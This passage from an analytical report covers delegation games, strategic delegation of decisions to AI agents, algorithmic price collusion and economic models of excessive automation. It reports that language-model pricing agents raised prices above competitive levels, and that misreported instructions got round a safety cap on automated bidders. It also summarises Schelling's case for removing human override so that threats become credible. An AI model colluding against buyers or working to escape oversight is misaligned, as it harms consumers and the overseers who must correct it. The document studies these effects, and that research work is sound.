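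Delegates that want nearly the same thing can do just as badly. The proof uses the traveller's dilemma, in which an airline has lost two identical suitcases and asks each owner to name a price. It pays both the lower price, adding a small bonus for the owner who named it and deducting a small penalty from the other. If both name the same price above the minimum, either could gain by going slightly lower, so the only equilibrium is for both to name the lowest price allowed. As the range of allowed prices widens, the bonus and penalty become so small relative to it that the owners' preferences are almost identical, but the equilibrium leaves them with almost none of the money they could have had.

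Small errors can also compound. Suppose two delegates earn 1 each if both choose well. If one chooses badly, the other can earn 0.01, 0.0095 or nothing, depending on its reply. When both choose badly and earn 0.0095 each, each gets 95% of the most it could earn given the other's mistake, but less than 1% of what it would have earned if both had chosen well. If an evaluation tested each delegate separately against the other's actual behaviour, each would have an individual capability of 0.95, and both might pass.

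All three proofs show only that such games exist. In many games, play stays close to an exact equilibrium despite a small mistake, and for these games Sourbut and colleagues derive a much smaller limit on the damage.

### Random games and inference from data

Sourbut and colleagues also tested less contrived cases by generating delegation games with random payoffs and about ten outcomes each. They varied one measure at a time while holding the other three at 0.9, and averaged the principals' payoffs over 25 games at each setting. The principals did better as any of the four measures rose. Alignment mattered more than capability, which they attribute to coordination being easy in small games. The pattern held in games with up to 1,000 outcomes, although the theoretical limits became looser.

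For each level of capability, these simulations select the outcomes that fit the definition and average their value to the principals, without any AI systems making decisions. Random payoffs seldom produce a prisoner's dilemma, and with collective alignment held at 0.9, the players mostly want the same thing. The results therefore support the mathematics but are weak evidence about rivals such as the lenders.

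Another set of tests used 100 random games of various sizes to check whether an observer could estimate the four measures from a sample of outcomes and payoffs. Alignment was far easier to estimate than capability, because it only requires comparing a delegate's payoffs with its principal's in the outcomes that occurred. Estimating capability requires comparing those outcomes with others that the delegates could have reached but did not. Observers also need to see the delegates act both separately and together to distinguish individual from collective capability. Even then, the paper's method gives only upper limits on capability.

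A lender would have the same difficulty, because its records show which approved loans went bad but not whether the refused applicants would have repaid. Alignment may also be hard to measure in practice, since the tests assume that the observer knows the delegates' payoffs, and nobody knows these for a commercial AI system.

### When obedient delegates leave principals worse off

Suppose both lenders have now handed their lending to AI delegates. Each delegate decides whether to refer doubtful applications to a loan officer or approve them itself. The payoffs are those of the first prisoner's dilemma: 3 each if both delegates refer, 2 each if both approve, and, if only one approves, 4 for that one and 1 for the other.

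A perfectly obedient delegate maximises its own lender's profit. Approving is dominant, so both delegates approve and each lender earns 2.

If each delegate maximises its own lender's profit plus 0.6 times the rival's, referring becomes the dominant strategy and each lender earns 3. When the other delegate refers, referring scores 3 + 1.8 = 4.8 and approving scores 4 + 0.6 = 4.6. When the other approves, referring scores 1 + 2.4 = 3.4 and approving scores 2 + 1.2 = 3.2.

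The table gives the alignment measures for both cases, using the norm from the paper's simulations.

| | Obedient delegates | Delegates that also weigh the rival's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Individual alignment | 1 | 0.70 |
| Collective alignment | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| What both delegates do | Approve | Refer |
| Each lender's profit | 2 | 3 |

Each lender earns more from a delegate that is less faithful to it. This is consistent with the theorem, which only sets an upper limit on the loss, so the misalignment term can grow while the actual loss falls to zero.

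Any weight above one half on the rival's profit would work, because approving gains a lender 1 and costs its rival 2. Apt and Schäfer (2011) study such thresholds in general in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*. They ask what fraction of the total payoff each player must add to its own payoff before a jointly best outcome becomes an equilibrium. For the lenders the fraction is 1, because adding the total counts a lender's own profit twice and its rival's once, which gives the rival's profit a relative weight of one half.

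Whether adding players raises or lowers the required fraction depends on how the benefits of restraint spread. If each cooperator pays 1 to give every other player 2, the fraction falls from 1 with two players to 1/17 with ten, because each cooperator then helps nine others. In a public goods game, all players share the proceeds of every contribution equally. If the group gets back 1.5 times what its members put in, the fraction rises from 0.5 with two players to 1.7 with ten. The shared oversight loss in the lender model is closer to the public goods game, because all the lenders share the damage.

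Apt and Schäfer find that no finite fraction is enough for some games, including Cournot competition, a standard model in which firms choose how much to produce. Close to the joint optimum, a firm that produces slightly more makes a real gain and barely reduces the group's total profit, so some incentive to overproduce always remains. A lender that chose what percentage of its loans to review could face the same problem. Giving more weight to the rival would move the lenders closer to the joint optimum, but they would never reach it.

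Even in the two-option case, a lender has no reason to adopt the more considerate delegate, whichever delegate its rival uses. It would earn 1 instead of 2 against a rival with an obedient delegate, and 3 instead of 4 against a rival with a considerate one. The choice of delegate is therefore another prisoner's dilemma, with the same four payoffs as before. In some other games, a principal can gain by giving its delegate an objective that differs from its own, because of how rivals respond.

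The lenders could instead keep obedient delegates and change their own payoffs by exchanging shares of profit. If each kept a little under two thirds of its profit and gave the rest to the other, referring would be dominant for an obedient delegate. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) studies the largest share that players can keep while making cooperation dominant. In one game, three players form a ring and each one's cooperation helps only the next. They can keep three quarters of their rewards if they direct the transfers to the right neighbour, but only three fifths if each shares equally with the others.

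*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) estimated this share in simulated worlds where AI agents learn by trial and error. In one world with seven agents, the group's average total reward was 540 when each agent kept 29% of its own reward, but 45% lower, at 295, when each kept 33%. A deal between rival banks would need someone to verify the profits, which the simulation does automatically.

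Obedient delegates could also reach 3 each without any change in payoffs if they could bind themselves, for example through a mediator or a program that cooperates only with programs like itself. In the model, that ability would count as higher collective capability.

Either remedy can hurt people outside the game. A delegate that values the rival lender's profit has less reason to undercut that lender's interest rates, so the change that restores careful review could also make loans more expensive. The four measures, like the payoff tables, leave out the borrowers' losses. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) classify this danger as collusion, which is cooperation where others do not want it, as in a market that depends on competition. They distinguish it from miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, and conflict, where agents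 with different goals fail to cooperate. They cite the delegation-game results, among others, and call for more work on making AI systems cooperate. The lenders' case suggests that researchers doing this work also have to decide whose losses count.

### Principals who can choose

The model gives each principal exactly one delegate, although a lender may use several, and one vendor's system may serve both lenders. It also assumes full delegation, so a principal cannot overrule its delegate, replace it or decide to do without one. The four measures therefore help determine how well the lenders do when both delegate, but not whether they would do better by leaving the decisions to people. Sourbut and colleagues suggest extending the model to principals that can act themselves and to other pairings of principals and delegates.

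Payoffs alone may not predict how people would use such a choice. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) describes an experiment in which 243 people negotiated in groups with different kinds of AI help. They preferred an AI that advised them, but they earned the most when they had access to one that negotiated for them. The delegate was no more capable than the adviser, but people often changed or ignored the adviser's recommendations. If lenders were equally reluctant to delegate, they would do so less than a payoff table predicts.

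Principals can also choose what to tell a delegate. Dube (2026) proves in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* that honest instructions are best for a principal exactly when they lead the delegate to the best action that any instructions could produce. Otherwise, the most a principal can gain by misdescribing its wishes is the difference in value to it between that best action and the one the delegate takes under honest instructions.

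In one of the paper's examples, a safety rule caps an automated bidder at 40% of the value its principal reports, but the best bid is 50% of the true value. A principal that values an item at 100 can get the bid back to 50 by reporting 125. Dube imposed a similar cap on language models from five providers and found that inflated reports earned more than honest ones with every model.

This makes individual alignment harder to measure, because an observer who took the principal's instructions at face value would compare the delegate's behavior with preferences the principal does not have.

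## Choosing a delegate to change what rivals do

A principal may choose a delegate whose aims differ from its own because rivals who know those aims will act differently. Economists call this strategic delegation. It gives firms and states a reason to hand over decisions even when the delegate is no cheaper, faster or more accurate than they are. So far, this report has treated such differences in aims as accidents of design. Sourbut and colleagues do not focus on how principals respond to each other's choice of delegate.

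### Schelling's agents

The economist Thomas Schelling described the idea in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), using the example of a house worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. The buyer can say that $16,000 is his limit, but the seller has no reason to believe him. If the buyer is instead an agent whose board has authorised no more than $16,000 and cannot meet again for months, a seller who knows this can either accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

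Here the agent helps because its instructions are visible and hard to change. An agent can also help because it has incentives of its own. An insurance company's threat to sue after an accident is more convincing than a motorist's, because the company will have other accidents to deal with and has to protect its reputation.

Such tactics are dangerous because both sides can use them. If a buyer and seller each mail a binding offer before receiving the other's, they may commit themselves to incompatible prices and lose a sale that both wanted.

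Schelling (1980; first edition 1960) gives a numerical example in *The Strategy of Conflict*. One player, Column, chooses left or right. The other, Row, sees the choice and then picks top or bottom. A third person, the agent, also receives a payoff but starts with no power to decide. Each cell lists the payoffs to Row, Column and the agent, in that order.

| | Column picks left | Column picks right |
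|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 5, 3, 2 | 0, 2, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 4, 1 | 1, 5, 0 |

Row would respond to left with top and to right with bottom. Column therefore picks right and gets 5, leaving Row with 1. But the agent prefers top whatever Column does. If Row irreversibly hands his move to the agent, Column would get only 2 by picking right, so it picks left and gets 3. Row's payoff rises from 1 to 5. Even if he has to pay the agent's 2 himself, he keeps 3.

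If Column did pick right, the agent's choice would lower Row's payoff by 1. Row gains from appointing the agent only because Column expects that choice and so avoids picking right. Row must also give up the power to overrule the agent, because otherwise Column would pick right, knowing that Row would step in.

Human oversight usually protects a principal from its delegate, but here it would destroy the delegate's value. A state that wants others to believe its threats may therefore have a reason besides speed or cost to remove people from the decision. Schelling mentions a proposal to give nuclear weapons to European governments, which supporters argued would strengthen deterrence because other countries might think those governments less hesitant than the United States. The same reasoning would support a retaliation system that no officer could stop, though officers would then be unable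 to prevent retaliation after a false alarm.

### Managers who want to sell more

John Vickers brought strategic delegation into the study of competing firms in 1985. *Delegation and Firms' Ability to Collude* (Lambertini and Trombetta, 1998) sets out his model and extends it to firms that compete repeatedly. In this version of Cournot competition, two firms make the same product at a unit cost of *c*. The price is *a* minus their combined output, so every extra unit lowers the price for both.

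An owner can run the firm for profit or hire a manager who maximises profit plus a bonus for each unit sold. The rival sees the bonus before the firms choose their outputs. A manager with a bonus of 15 per unit acts as if each unit cost 15 less to make. The bonus need not raise the manager's total pay, because the owner can reduce the fixed part of the salary. Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd developed an equivalent model in 1987, in which managers maximise a mixture of profit and sales revenue.

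Let a be 100 and c be 40. A profit-seeking firm's best output is then half the difference between 60 and its rival's output. If neither owner hires a manager, each firm makes 20 units, the price is 60 and each earns a profit of 400.

Suppose only firm A's owner hires a manager. The best bonus is 15, which leads the manager to make 30 units. Firm B's best reply is to cut its output to 15. The price falls to 55, but A sells twice as much as B and earns 450, while B earns 225.

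A's owner could not have achieved this by announcing an output of 30. Once B had cut back to 15, A's most profitable output would have been 22.5, and B would have known that. The manager makes the announcement believable because he wants to produce more than is good for the firm.

B's owner can do the same. When both hire managers, the best bonus for each is 12. Neither firm cuts its output, and both earn less than they did without managers. The last column gives each firm's profit as a multiple of (a − c)², and this multiple is the same for any values of a and c.

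| Who hires a manager | Output of A and B | Price | Profit of A and B | In units of (a − c)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither owner | 20, 20 | 60 | 400, 400 | 1/9, 1/9 |
| Only A's owner | 30, 15 | 55 | 450, 225 | 1/8, 1/16 |
| Both owners | 24, 24 | 52 | 288, 288 | 2/25, 2/25 |

Hiring a manager is the dominant strategy, since an owner earns 450 rather than 400 if the rival does not hire one, and 288 rather than 225 if the rival does. Both owners therefore hire managers and earn 288 each, though they would earn 400 each if neither did, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

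Buyers' surplus, the total difference between the most they would have paid for each unit and the price, rises from 800 when neither owner delegates to 1,152 when both do. This increase of 352 exceeds the owners' combined loss of 224, so a regulator who counted everyone would prefer that both delegate. In the lender model, no one gains from the shared oversight loss.

The dilemma also depends on the firms having similar costs. If B's unit cost rises to 55 while A's stays at 40, A earns 625 and B earns 100 without managers. If both owners hire managers, A earns 648 and B earns 18. Delegating is still the dominant strategy for both, but A, the lower-cost producer, no longer prefers that neither firm delegate. *Sales or Profits* (Brady, 2025) identifies six types of industry equilibrium when costs can differ between firms, and finds the prisoner's dilemma in only some cost scenarios. So if an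 AI system cuts costs much more at one firm than at its rival, the firms may disagree about whether they have a problem.

### Managers who keep prices up

The result reverses when firms compete by setting prices. In *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, Sklivas (1987) models owners who choose their managers' incentives under quantity competition and under price competition. Strategic delegation moves firms towards perfect competition when they choose quantities and towards collusion when they choose prices.

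An invented example shows why. Two firms make similar but not identical products at no cost. The number of units each sells is 140 minus its own price plus two thirds of its rival's price. An owner now earns the most by deducting a penalty from the manager's score for each unit sold, which makes the manager less keen to win customers and more willing to raise the price. The best penalty is about 27 per unit if only one owner delegates and 28 if both do.

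| Who hires a manager | Price of A and B | Profit of A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither owner | 105, 105 | 11,025, 11,025 |
| Only A's owner | 120, 110 | 11,200, 12,100 |
| Both owners | 126, 126 | 12,348, 12,348 |

Delegating is again the dominant strategy, but this time it leaves both owners better off, so the game is a harmony game if delegating counts as cooperation. Buyers pay 126 instead of 105 and get fewer goods. A cartel would charge 210 and earn 14,700 per firm. The owners gain a little over a third of the extra profit a cartel would bring them, without agreeing on anything.

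The best kind of manager for an owner to choose depends on how the rival reacts. When firms compete on output, an aggressive manager commits the firm to producing more, and the owner gains because the rival does best to produce less. When they compete on price, the owner gains from a soft manager, who commits the firm to a higher price, because the rival then does best to raise its own price too. Economists call outputs in the first model strategic substitutes and prices in the second strategic complements.

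Lenders compete on both interest rates and the amount they lend. If they competed mainly on rates, each would want an AI system that was slow to undercut its rival, and borrowers would pay higher rates as a result. If they competed mainly on the amount they lent, each might want a system that approved loans readily. That system could help borrowers by making credit cheaper, but it would also approve more doubtful applications, adding to the shared oversight loss. The fact that two lenders have both delegated doesn't show which of these has happened.

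### When the rival cannot see the instructions

This assumes that the rival knows what the manager wants. Suppose firm B in the output example cannot see A's contract. If B expects 30 units from A and cuts back to 15, A's owner can secretly cancel the bonus, make 22.5 units and earn about 506 instead of 450. B can work this out too, so it has no reason to cut back. Both firms return to 20 units and a profit of 400 each.

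Katz (1991) proves a general version of this result in *Game-Playing Agents*. Hidden contracts do not change the Nash equilibrium outcomes if everyone knows that two conditions hold. Some contract must solve the ordinary problems between principal and agent, such as getting the agent to work hard. The principal and agent must also have the same preferences over income and effort.

Katz adds that these conditions typically fail, and that an ordinary contract may then commit the principal as a side effect. For example, if managers dislike risk and owners usually protect them from part of any loss, rivals can expect a manager to gamble more than an owner would, even if they never read the contract. Rivals believe this because managers' dislike of risk gives owners a reason to offer such protection, whether or not it influences rivals.

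Public contracts can do much more than the bonuses in Vickers's model. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991), in *Observable Contracts*, prove that if everyone knows the contracts, any Pareto-optimal outcome can become the unique equilibrium of the delegation game. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. As Lambertini and Trombetta explain, this works because agents can respond to each other's contracts, whereas the managers in the earlier models respond only to the market. In the output example, the owners could use such contracts to hold output at 15 units each and earn 450 each, which is as much as a cartel could earn. (Programs that cooperate only with programs like themselves rely on the same idea.)

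The proof requires the owners to stick to the contracts they sign. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* describes a delegate as a commitment device when its instructions are irreversible, so a contract that an owner can quietly rewrite should be worth little. In *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate*, however, two firms can renegotiate contracts until the contracts become common knowledge, just before the managers start to compete. The contracts keep their strategic value because renegotiation ends before the competition begins. Renegotiation also lets the owners reach many more outcomes, including the cartel's profit. None of these outcomes gives an owner less than the delegation equilibrium without renegotiation, which is 288 in the example.

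### Prompts, weights and commitment

An AI system's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and on its prompt, the instructions its operator gives it. A rival usually sees neither. Even a rival that had read the prompt could not rely on it, because the operator can rewrite it in seconds. If Katz's conditions held, delegating to such a system would commit the principal to almost nothing.

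Fixing the weights would not be enough, because a firm that published its model but kept its prompt private could still steer it. The principal in Dube's example got round the cap on its automated bidder in much the same way.

An AI system could be a better commitment if someone other than its principal controlled it. A vendor might sell one model to a whole industry and refuse to let customers retrain it. Rivals could then learn how the model behaves from their own copies. Because the vendor would have trained that behavior for its own reasons, the behavior might bind a customer incidentally, as Katz's ordinary contracts do. If a regulator had to approve every change to a lending system, the system's instructions would also be harder to alter, though rivals would still need some way to learn them.

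Secrecy has opposite effects in the two examples. If instructions are hidden and the conditions for Katz's result hold, the owners who choose outputs go back to earning 400 instead of 288, and buyers lose the lower price. The owners who choose prices go back to earning 11,025 instead of 12,348, and buyers gain. A rule that made lenders disclose their AI systems' instructions might therefore help a regulator find a reckless system but also help the lenders keep interest rates high. Hiding the instructions would remove the strategic motive for delegating, but lenders would still delegate to save wages and approve loans faster.

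### Pricing software and collusion

Firms that compete repeatedly may not need to see each other's instructions, because they can react to each other's prices. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated sellers whose algorithms learned to set prices by trial and error. The algorithms learned to charge more than the competitive price without exchanging messages. When one cut its price, the other did too, and both prices then gradually rose again.

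*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) looked for a similar effect among German petrol stations. Where two stations shared a local market, margins rose only if both had adopted pricing software. Better demand forecasting alone does not easily explain this, because it should help a station whatever its neighbour does. However, the researchers had to infer from pricing patterns which stations used the software, so the evidence is less direct than that from the simulations.

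In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had language models set prices against each other, and the prices quickly rose above the competitive level. Seemingly innocuous phrases in the prompts substantially affected how far they rose. An owner could therefore get a soft delegate unintentionally, or choose one by testing prompts and keeping the most profitable.

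Lambertini and Trombetta calculate how patient firms must be to sustain collusion in the output model. They measure patience by the discount factor, the value today of one pound of profit earned in the next period. A firm that cheats gains once, and then its rival stops cooperating for good.

| What the two sides agree on | Lowest discount factor that sustains it |
|---|---|
| Owners agree not to hire managers | 25/81, or about 0.31 |
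| Firms, or their managers, agree on cartel outputs | 9/17, or about 0.53 |
| Owners agree on bonuses while managers compete | 25/41, or about 0.61 |

The agreement not to delegate is the easiest to keep. An owner who breaks it earns 450 instead of 400 for one period, but both owners then earn only 288 in every later period. The agreement on bonuses is the hardest to keep, because an owner who cheats can have an aggressive manager compete against the rival's restrained one.

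Owners who are too impatient to collude can still earn the cartel's profit if their managers are patient enough to collude for them. Pricing software might serve as an extremely patient manager. If it updates prices every hour, it only has to weigh profit now against profit an hour from now, which is worth practically as much. Impatience would then hardly limit collusion, though the software would still have to detect when a rival cheated and have learned to respond.

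Rivals might also delegate their decisions to the same platform. In *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness*, Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg (2026) find that an intermediary cannot move players away from strictly dominant strategies if it cannot punish clients that leave. In the output example, such a platform could not stop the owners from hiring managers and earning 288 each.

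A stronger intermediary can direct its remaining clients to act against any client that leaves. It can then sustain any outcome that gives each client at least what it could guarantee itself under such an attack. An owner can guarantee itself 288 by hiring a manager, so this intermediary could keep both owners at 400 by threatening to hire an aggressive manager against either one that left.

Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg also study contests, which economists use to model research races, lawsuits and elections. Contestants might prefer to share the prize without the effort of competing for it. In broad classes of two-player contests, an intermediary that cannot punish players cannot arrange this if the contest has a Nash equilibrium in which each player has a single best action. This is reassuring when the contestants are suppliers trying to rig a competition, but it also means that two AI laboratories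 in such a contest would be unable to use this kind of platform to slow their race.

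## Automation beyond the collective optimum: the economic models

In the earlier tables, a lender either kept its reviewers or dropped them. Most firms instead choose how much of their work to automate, and rivals can automate too much without automating everything. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas calculate the size of this excess with a model in which each firm can choose any automation rate from 0 to 100%. The all-or-nothing version of their model appeared above, with lost consumer demand as the shared loss.

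### Seven firms and a shrinking market

N identical firms sell the same product. Either a worker or an AI system can perform each task, and both produce the same output. The worker costs w and the AI costs c, so automating a task saves s = w − c.

The worker who loses the task recovers a fraction η of the lost wage through a new job or benefits. Workers spend a fraction λ of their income on the sector's product. Each automated task therefore reduces the sector's sales by ℓ = λ(1 − η)w.

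In the paper's illustration, the wage is 1 and the AI costs 0.30, so automating a task saves s = 0.70. Workers spend half their income in the sector, and those who lose their jobs recover 30% of their income. Each automated task therefore reduces the sector's sales by ℓ = 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. With seven firms sharing the sector's revenue equally, the firm that automates the task loses 0.05 in sales and its six rivals together lose 0.30.

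Some tasks are harder to hand over than others. A firm that has already automated a fraction α of its tasks pays kα to integrate the next one. Automating that task changes its profit by s − ℓ/N − kα, so it stops when this reaches zero:

separate choice: α = (s − ℓ/N)/k

If the firms decided together, they would count the whole loss of sales:

joint optimum: α = (s − ℓ)/k

The difference is the over-automation wedge, the gap between the rate rivals choose separately and the rate that maximises their joint profit:

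wedge: ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k

With k = 1, each firm automates 65% of its tasks, although all would earn the most if each automated 35%. The table shows one firm's results when all seven choose the same rate, as percentages of its wage bill before any firm automated.

| Automation rate | Saving on labour | Lost sales | Integration cost | Change in profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 35%, the joint optimum | 24.5 | 12.3 | 6.1 | +6.1 |
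| 65%, the separate choice | 45.5 | 22.8 | 21.1 | +1.6 |

A firm that went back to 35% alone would lose 4.5% of its old wage bill, while each of its six rivals would gain 1.5%. Rivals' layoffs reduce a firm's sales by the same amount whatever the firm does, so 65% is its dominant strategy even if the others go back first.

The joint optimum is based only on the owners' profits. Workers lose income with every automated task, so a planner who also cared about wages would choose a rate below 35%. With these parameter values, a planner who gave workers' income half the weight of owners' profits would allow no automation.

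### What the result depends on

As the all-or-nothing version showed, the owners would face no trap with the same numbers if integration cost nothing, because s is twice ℓ. Full automation would be the joint optimum and would raise every firm's profit by 35% of its old wage bill. The firms in the table automate past the joint optimum because each task costs more to integrate than the last. Once 35% of tasks are automated, the cost of integrating another task plus the sector's lost sales exceeds the saving.

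With ℓ at 0.35, the all-or-nothing dilemma arises only if the saving is between 0.05 and 0.35, which means the AI costs between 65% and 95% of the wage. The owners therefore face the dilemma when AI is only slightly cheaper than people. If it cost less than 65% of the wage, they would all gain by automating everything, though the workers would still lose their wages.

When firms face integration costs, cheaper AI raises the level of automation they choose separately and the level that is best for them jointly by the same amount. The gap between them stays at 30 percentage points until the separately chosen level reaches 100%. AI that produces more per task has a different effect, because it also lets a firm take sales from its rivals.

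The sign of the wedge depends on how much people who lose their jobs earn afterwards. If they move to work that pays just as well, η is 1, no demand disappears and the wedge is zero. If they move to better-paid work, ℓ becomes negative. If they earn 20% more than before, for example, each automated task adds 0.10 to the sector's sales, but the firm that automated it gets only a seventh of that. Rivalry would then lead the firms to automate too little, about 71% of their tasks when 80% would be best for them.

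Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that past technologies often led to better-paid work eventually, and that building data centres creates skilled jobs now. They still expect η to be below 1, because studies of people who lost their jobs in earlier upheavals found large and lasting falls in earnings. These findings are compatible with the growth of better-paid work, since the new jobs may go to people other than those who lost the old ones.

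### Excessive automation without rivals

Other economists have reasons for thinking that firms automate too much, and some of these would apply to a firm with no competitors.

In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo describe "so-so technologies", which are good enough to replace workers but hardly more productive than them. Very productive machines make goods cheaper and create demand for labour elsewhere, but so-so technologies create little new demand to offset the jobs they remove.

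Even a small saving from automation can benefit the economy, but automation is excessive when the firm saves money and the economy as a whole does not. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) argues that American taxes encourage too much automation because they fall more heavily on labour than on capital. Suppose an employer pays 100 for a job, of which 25 is tax, and an untaxed machine can do it for 90. The firm saves 10 by buying the machine, but if the worker's time is worth the 75 she takes home, the economy has spent 90 to save 75. A monopolist facing the same taxes would also buy the machine, so this distortion does not depend on competition between firms.

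In *Inefficient Automation*, Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi (2025) model displaced workers who need time to find new work and cannot borrow much while they look. Firms discount future profits at the market interest rate, but these workers value money now far more than that rate implies. Firms ignore this difference and automate too fast, so Beraja and Zorzi conclude that a government should slow automation even if it has no wish to redistribute income. The loss falls on workers rather than on other firms, so this result does not depend on rivalry between firms either.

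*Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) models a different shared cost, the risk of revolt. As firms automate, owners' share of national income rises, and workers become more likely to revolt successfully. No single firm has reason to take this risk into account. A state that served the owners would therefore want to limit automation, much as a planner would in the demand model. But it could also redistribute income or repress dissent, and in this paper's model it prefers repression unless the threat of revolt is quite weak or the country has very little capital. Repression then allows more automation, so owners can evidently solve their own collective problem in a way that leaves everyone else worse off.

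Firms can also automate too slowly. In April 2026 Meta began recording employees' keystrokes and screens to train its AI systems, and more than 1,600 employees signed a petition against it. Gans and Landry (2026), in *Training Your Replacement*, use this episode to introduce a model in which an AI can learn a job only from the person doing it. That person can cooperate, shirk, or work normally while keeping the system from learning much. Because successful training ends the job anyway, the threat of dismissal is somewhat weaker, and the firm must pay more for the same effort. If it pays only wages, it may train the AI more slowly and adopt it less often than would be efficient. A believable promise of a bonus of the right size on completion removes the delay.

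| Account | What goes wrong | Does it need several firms? |
|---|---|---|
| Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas | Each firm ignores the sales its rivals lose | Yes |
| Acemoglu and colleagues | Each firm ignores its effect on the risk of revolt | Yes |
| Acemoglu and Restrepo | Taxes make workers look dearer than they are | No |
| Beraja and Zorzi | Firms ignore that people without work cannot borrow | No |
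| Gans and Landry | Workers have reason to obstruct training, so automation may be too slow | No |

When a firm automates a job that it should not have, its rivals may have played no part in the decision.

### Where the unpaid wages go

An old objection to the demand model is that wages a firm stops paying do not vanish. *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (Economic Forces, 2026) makes this case against a widely read scenario by Citrini Research, in which AI causes an economic crisis in 2028. The essay appeared in February, shortly before *The AI Layoff Trap*, so it is not a reply to that paper, but most of its arguments apply to it. Every dollar of output is a dollar of somebody's income. If labour's share of income fell from 56% to 46%, the difference would go to owners, who would spend some of it and save the rest, and their savings would finance investment.

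Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas test a version of this. If owners spend half their profits on the sector's product, the automation level that firms choose separately falls from 65% to about 61%, while the joint optimum stays at 35%. The gap closes only if owners spend all their profits on that product.

This answers the objection only within one sector. Owners who buy nothing from the seven firms may buy yachts or data centres, and the people who build those have wages to spend. The paper considers its single-sector model conservative because layoffs in one industry reduce spending in others. But the model also omits the owners' spending in other industries, so it could equally overstate the loss of demand.

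Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also add up wages and profits in money without counting what customers save when prices fall. In their baseline model, an automated task produces as much as a human one, so the sector's output never falls. When workers have less to spend, the price drops until everything sells, and customers save on the same goods what the firms lose in revenue. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge the omission when they discuss more productive AI, but it affects the baseline too, and it makes their description of the loss as pure waste hard to accept without a fuller account of who buys the product.

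Lower prices can also offset job losses from automation. Tadepalli (2026), in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI*, points out that when automation makes something cheaper, people may buy so much more of it that producing it takes more workers than before. If AI took over 40% of the work of processing a loan, lenders would need as many staff as before once they made two thirds more loans. Economic Forces gives the example of American bank tellers, whose numbers rose after cash machines arrived because branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them. Whether demand responds this strongly depends on the product. The baseline model cannot capture this effect because its output is fixed.

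Wages might also fall, which would make workers cheaper to keep. If the wage in the example halves to 0.50 and the AI still costs 0.30, each firm automates 17.5% of its tasks, while the joint optimum is 2.5%. This wedge of 15 percentage points is half its earlier size, but only because displaced workers have less pay to lose.

### A slump or a boom

Fornaro and Wolf (2026) answer most of these objections together in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* by modelling a whole economy, including owners' spending and investment. In their model, workers spend all their pay. Capitalists, who represent roughly the richest tenth of the population, value wealth for its own sake and save a growing share of their income as they get richer.

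In their simulation, advances in AI gradually raise capital's share of income from 40% to 43% and raise what the economy could produce by 10%. But if the central bank keeps the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) unchanged, actual output ends up about 7% below its starting level, because income has moved from people who spend it to people who save much of it. Investment does not make up for the lost spending. Automation makes capital more useful, but weak sales make it less useful, and in this case the two effects cancel exactly.

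Fornaro and Wolf call the result a paradox of productivity. Each firm automates to cut its costs and sell more, but together they reduce total spending, possibly by so much that even the firms that automated sell less. This is the same externality as in the seven-firm model, and here it reduces output as well as profits.

If the central bank instead sets interest rates to keep everyone employed, the same technology produces a boom. Investment rises first. Workers' consumption falls initially, then rises above its original level as the economy builds more capital.

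So Economic Forces is right that an economy has a brake, but it may not work automatically, and it has limits. At first, full employment requires lower real wages, and since employers seldom cut nominal pay, prices have to rise instead. Later, weak consumer demand may require an interest rate below zero, which central banks can hardly set. Fornaro and Wolf say they are not predicting a slump.

How far demand falls depends largely on how much the owners want to buy. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* describes an extreme case in which they already have enough of everything and would not buy more even at very low prices. Income that shifts from workers to owners then adds little to demand.

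New kinds of work have the opposite effect. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) includes them in a model where weak sales squeeze firms' margins, which drives firms to automate even faster. A one-period model cannot include this feedback. The spiral becomes explosive only if AI displaces workers faster than new tasks and the self-correcting part of the feedback can offset. According to the paper, new tasks have roughly kept pace with automation in the past. A fast enough technology could break that pattern, but the model cannot predict whether AI will be that fast.

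Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas have themselves become a little more cautious. In March, their abstract stated that only a tax on automation could eliminate the excess. The version that Ganz (2026), in *Marx, Keynes, and A.I*, quotes in August drops the "only" and describes the model as one of "a transitioning economy". That is a sensible place to put the argument, because the demand loss is largest while people are still looking for new work. (Ganz himself recognises Marx in it, who thought that competition forces each capitalist to undermine the conditions that all of them need.)

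### The American economy in late 2026

A demand slump is not visible in the American figures. Output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, and consumer spending and AI investment both contributed to the latest upward revision (Axios, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026). Unemployment was 4.0% in November, but hiring had stalled, and employers cut a net 6,000 jobs that month (HRD America, *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*, 2026).

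Companies have blamed few layoffs on AI. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 from May 2023 to October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), or about one for every 770 of the 160 million American workers. Goldman also estimates that data centre construction employs 319,000 more people than the earlier trend would predict, but a marketing assistant who loses her job to a language model is unlikely to move quickly into construction.

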